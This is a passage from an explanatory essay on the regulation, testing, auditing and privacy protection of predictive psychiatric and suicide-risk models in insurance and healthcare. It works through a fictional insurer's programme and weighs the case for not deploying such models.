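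The act therefore permits an insurer to price by psychiatric risk, subject to those duties and other law. It also applies different rules to the same model depending on how the insurer uses it. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists a system that predicts medical costs to set premiums as high-risk. A system that finds people who need preventive care falls outside the rule on public services, as long as nobody uses its results to influence access to care. Claims management falls outside the insurance rule, even though the Commission accepts that it might affect what members get from their policy. A European version of ALERT might therefore fall outside the insurance rule, although it could count as high-risk if a company ran it for a public health service.

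These examples follow the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. Insurers' own experts want the act to cover less. In its *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe asks the Commission not to treat traditional statistical models as high-risk by default, because people can interpret them and professionals oversee them. The Mental Health Research Network's suicide model is fairly traditional, yet a flag from it can harm someone as much as one from a neural network. But the association would still apply the stricter rules when a model directly determines access, price or coverage, and that test matters more than the type of model.

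None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for insurance and public services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Software that predicts illness for clinicians will often count as a medical device, and the duties for high-risk AI in medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private insurer that introduced a pricing model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could avoid the duties indefinitely.

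### When a score counts as a decision

Organisations often say that a score only informs a human decision. The EU's Court of Justice examined that defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

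The GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, itself makes such a decision when it produces a credit score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise the loan applicant would have no remedy, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to.

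If a European life insurer bought a psychiatric score from another company and nearly always followed it, then under the SCHUFA ruling the seller would probably be making an automated decision about each applicant. Because the score uses health data, the GDPR would allow this only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The same restriction would apply even if an employee approved each refusal without considering the case.

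The ruling gives less protection against outreach, because a phone call offering help, even if it frightens someone, probably affects them less than being refused a loan. The ruling could give more protection if the score alone decided who got a scarce place at a clinic.

In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of how such a system used their data, and that a complicated formula does not count as an explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

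### Testing a model before acting on it

An organisation can run a model for several months without showing anyone the scores, then compare its predictions with what happened. This *silent test* shows how many flags would have been wrong where staff would use the model. This local test is needed because published suicide models did much worse in Massachusetts than in the health systems that built them.

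The drawback of testing a model without acting on its scores is that the organisation predicts that certain people are in danger and does nothing about it. For a first test, it can avoid this by using old records. It can also score current patients but seal the results until the test ends, so that no employee knowingly ignores a high score. Neither method shows whether outreach helps.

Testing also has to continue after a programme starts, because outreach changes the outcomes that the model predicts. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% risk of attempting suicide and good care halves it, so about 50 make an attempt instead of 100. If developers retrain the model on these records, it may estimate the risk for people with similar histories at 5% and stop flagging them, which would end the care that lowered the risk.

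Doukas and colleagues recommend holdout sets to deal with this problem. The organisation leaves a random group of patients out of the programme and compares them with everyone else, so it can measure both the model's accuracy and the effect of outreach. Withholding help from people at high risk would be cruel if the help were known to work, but the evidence for phoning flagged people is weak enough that random assignment is defensible, as long as everyone keeps their usual care and staff respond to any emergency.

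### Capacity and clinical review

Tying the threshold to available care prevents an organisation from warning people it can't help. Kaiser's managers in Northern California considered workload when they chose theirs. A stricter threshold misses more cases, however, because it excludes people whose risk is only slightly lower. An organisation could also set a strict threshold to save money and describe it as a clinical choice. Publishing the number of people above each threshold and the number of appointments available would make that harder.

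A clinician who reviews a flag can remove obvious mistakes, such as a mention of bipolar disorder in the notes that refers to the patient's uncle. But how well review works depends on how much time and freedom clinicians have. Psychologists made the final decisions under ALERT, but regulators alleged that the psychologists usually spent less than 12 minutes on a review. Doukas and colleagues also warn that explanations generated after a prediction can make clinicians too confident in it.

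An organisation can check its human review by measuring how often reviewers disagree with the model. If about 52 in 53 flags are wrong and reviewers still confirm 99 of every 100, the review catches almost none of the errors. The organisation could also ask reviewers to judge some charts before they see the score. This would take extra time, but it would show whether the score was influencing their judgement.

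### Notice, refusal and the right to contest

Notice lets people learn about a score before it affects them, and an opt-out lets them avoid being scored. Together they address the complaint about secrecy better than the other safeguards here, but only if people read the notice. An opt-out can also exclude the people who most need care. Doukas and colleagues point out that people with severe depression or schizophrenia may be especially likely to opt out of precision psychiatry, which would widen the gap between them and patients with milder disorders. This is a reason to keep ordinary care open to everyone who refuses a score, but it doesn't justify scoring them against their wishes.

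Patients can help design the notice and the programme. Three patient partners helped Penfold and colleagues design their survey about linking financial and court records, checking its language and which concerns it covered. About 17% of people of colour found the use of legal records unacceptable, compared with 26% of other respondents. The researchers had expected people of colour to object more, since courts have often treated them unfairly. Of the two main groups of respondents, the one willing to link its data preferred alerts to use a general phrase, such as "financial stress", while the more private group preferred no detail.

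Involving patients costs little compared with building a model, but there is no good evidence yet on whether it improves outcomes. The few patients who volunteer can't consent for everyone else. They also need the power to reject a plan as well as to improve its wording.

A right to contest a score is harder to design than a right to correct a bill. If Nora's file contains someone else's prescription, the insurer can delete it and recalculate the score. But if every entry is correct, she can't prove that a 1.9% risk is wrong. She would need other rights, such as the right to have a clinician assess her and to have the flag removed if the clinician finds no cause for concern. The insurer should also tell everyone who received the flag that it has been removed.

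People can contest a prediction more easily when they understand how it was made. Doukas and colleagues argue that in psychiatry interpretability should count for more than a small gain in accuracy. In the Aetna study, a simple rule based on earlier diagnoses found only about eight fewer future cases than the neural network for every 10,000 people aged 18. An insurer that used the rule could tell Nora in one sentence why it had flagged her.

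### Audits by group

An audit compares false alarms, missed cases and correct flags across groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex and age. In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers health care providers and insurers that receive federal health funding. Since 1 May 2025, its rules have required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision support tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools cause discrimination.

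The rules define these tools broadly enough to include software that predicts risk. Almost every psychiatric model uses age or sex, and many use diagnoses that can amount to disabilities, so the duty would still apply if race were removed from a model. But the rules don't require any particular statistical test, set an acceptable difference between groups or make organisations publish what they find, so a hospital could formally comply without learning that its model misses most suicides among Black patients.

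A separate federal rule required certified health record software to give users information about a predictive tool's inputs and fairness tests. In December 2025 the health department proposed to remove that requirement.

Many hospitals do not test their predictive models for bias. Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 65% of American hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had checked a model for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked one for bias. The hospitals reported their own practice in a survey, so the true figures may be lower.

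Auditors also need to know which group each patient belongs to, which is among the most sensitive information in a record. The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 so that more organisations can process such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary. A bigger obstacle is that some groups include too few patients who went on to have the outcome. Auditors need around 100 such patients in a group to estimate the model's sensitivity for that group to within about ten percentage points. Even Coley and colleagues' very large study had only 65 visits by Black patients that preceded a suicide.

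An audit can show that a model's error rates differ between groups, but it may not show how to fix the problem. If a group's records are sparse because its members can't get appointments, the remedy is better access to care. Lowering the model's risk threshold for that group would catch more of its future cases, but would also cause more false alarms and could break discrimination law.

### Protecting the records behind a model

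A secure research environment is a computer system where researchers can analyse records but not copy them out. Under the European Health Data Space, only people named in a permit may enter the system, which must log what they do. Staff check every download request so that only anonymous results leave. These controls reduce the risk of theft and casual copying, but they make research slower and more expensive. They can also fail, as when UK Biobank's researchers exported data from a platform meant to prevent it.

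*Federated learning* trains a model without pooling records. A coordinator sends the same starting model to several hospitals. Each hospital adjusts the model's weights using its own patients' records and returns only the adjusted weights. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients gives insomnia a weight of 0.2 and another with 30,000 gives it 0.4. The coordinator takes an average based on each hospital's number of patients, which gives 0.35. It sends the new weight back to the hospitals, and the process repeats until the weights barely change.

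In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends back only adjustments to the model. This leaves no central database for a hacker to steal, and a hospital can withdraw from later rounds of training. But the adjustments can reveal information about the records. In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han showed that an attacker could sometimes reconstruct training images and text from similar information. Federated learning also makes errors harder to investigate, because nobody can look at all the records together.

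*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. Let *M* be a procedure that adds random noise to a result, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's records. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

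Under differential privacy, one person's records can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

The number of flagged workers at Nora's 45-person company rose from six to seven when she joined, so her manager could work out that she was the seventh. The insurer could instead add random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the noise changes the count by two people on average, and the April report might show 5.1 or 8.6. The report can then change the odds that Nora was flagged by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the manager thought before the report that she had a 20% chance of being flagged, the report can raise that to no more than 29%, even if the manager knows everyone else's status.

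The protection weakens with each additional report. Twelve monthly reports with the same setting have a combined ε of 6. Since e^6 is about 403, the manager's estimate could rise as high as 99%. An insurer therefore needs to limit the total ε across all reports, and this limit is often called a privacy budget. The noise also makes small counts less useful, since an error of two people hardly matters in a count of 2,015 but makes a count of seven nearly useless.

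Developers can train a model with differential privacy, which limits each patient's influence on the weights and adds noise. This makes it harder to extract a patient's records from the finished model. It usually reduces accuracy, and Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that the loss can be larger for groups with little data. Protecting minority patients' records this way might therefore make the model worse at recognising when those patients are in danger.

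These technical measures protect the people whose records train a model, but not the person the model later scores. Suppose a model for predicting suicide attempts learns from other patients that insomnia, an antidepressant and an emergency visit often come before an attempt. An insurer can apply it to Nora's claims and get a score of 0.024 even if her records were never in the training data. To do so, the insurer has to read her real records and attach the result to her name. Adding enough noise to hide what her records show would also make the score useless for helping her.

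### One insurer's programme

Larkfield, a fictional American insurer, has 10,000 members turning 18. It plans to predict severe mental illness from their claims, using a model as accurate as the one in the Aetna study. The model would flag 2,015 members, 38 of whom would receive a diagnosis within a year. A nurse would phone every flagged member or their parents, and the flags would stay on file permanently. Larkfield would also report the number of flags to employers and share data with a sister company that sells life insurance.

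Larkfield first bars its claims reviewers, the employers and the life insurer from receiving flags or counts of flags, and it deletes each flag after a year. It trains the model in a secure environment with differential privacy, and a silent test confirms that the model is as accurate as expected. These steps reduce the risk of discrimination and leaks, but the model still produces 1,977 false alarms.

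Larkfield then writes to every member before calculating any scores. Suppose 35% decline, the same share who did not want a forecast in the German survey. If those who decline have average risk, the 6,500 who remain include about 44 future cases. Local clinics can assess 200 people a year, so Larkfield raises the threshold until the model flags only 200. At that threshold, a model of this accuracy might flag seven of the 44.

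Finally, each member's own doctor reviews the flag instead of a nurse making a call. Suppose the doctors set aside half of the false alarms and, by mistake, one of the seven correct flags. They then contact 103 people, six of whom will receive a diagnosis within the year, or about one in 17.

| Harm | What the safeguards achieve | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring without agreement | Members can refuse beforehand | Larkfield scores people who never read the letter |
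| False alarms | 97 people get an unnecessary call, down from 1,977 | Some of the 97 may become anxious or avoid their doctor |
| Missed cases | None; the number without a correct flag rises from 29 to 61 | The 61 depend on ordinary care |
| Exposure of the forecast | Fewer people can see it, and it lasts a year | Hackers or officials could obtain current flags, and doctors' notes may mention old ones |
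| Stigma | A doctor can offer help without using a frightening label | The flag may affect how the doctor interprets later symptoms |
| Discrimination | Reviewers, employers and the life insurer do not receive flags | Larkfield could change its rules, and other insurers could request a doctor's file |
| Unequal errors | Larkfield audits results every year | A group with 10% of members has about four future cases a year, so a useful estimate would take over 20 years |

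The safeguards greatly reduce false alarms, but they also greatly reduce the benefit. Six people might be assessed sooner, which would mainly help those who are already psychotic, since doctors have no proven way to prevent the illness. Larkfield would also have to pay for the letters, the silent test, the audits and 200 reviews by doctors.

### The case for not deploying

Larkfield could decide not to run the programme. If it makes no forecasts, it can't leak, sell or misuse them, and it needs no rule to keep them from its life insurance company. Doukas and colleagues write that researchers should not pursue precision-based work that lacks clinical utility. This principle seems to apply even more strongly to an insurer that would be acting on real people.

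The main reply is that doing nothing also harms people. Sixty-seven of Larkfield's members will be diagnosed within the year, and some are probably ill already. Doukas and colleagues note that delays caused by ethical debate can do harm, because untreated disorders can get worse. They say the risks of acting should be weighed against those of not acting. It would be unfair to count every harm from a mistaken call but ignore the harm to a teenager who spends another year hearing voices without help.

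That reply is right about what to compare, but Larkfield has other ways to help. It could pay for more places at early psychosis clinics, let young people book an assessment without a referral, or train family doctors to recognise early symptoms. These would reach people who have noticed something is wrong, without anyone searching the records of the other 9,933. They would miss people who don't recognise their illness or are afraid to ask for help, so they can't fully replace finding people earlier.

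The case for waiting is much weaker when a clinician uses a suicide risk score to decide what to ask at an appointment the patient has already booked. The patient has sought care and may soon be in danger, and the clinician can check the prediction in a few minutes. If an insurer believes its outreach could do as much good, it can offer the programme to a random half of the members who agree to take part and publish the results before extending it to anyone else.
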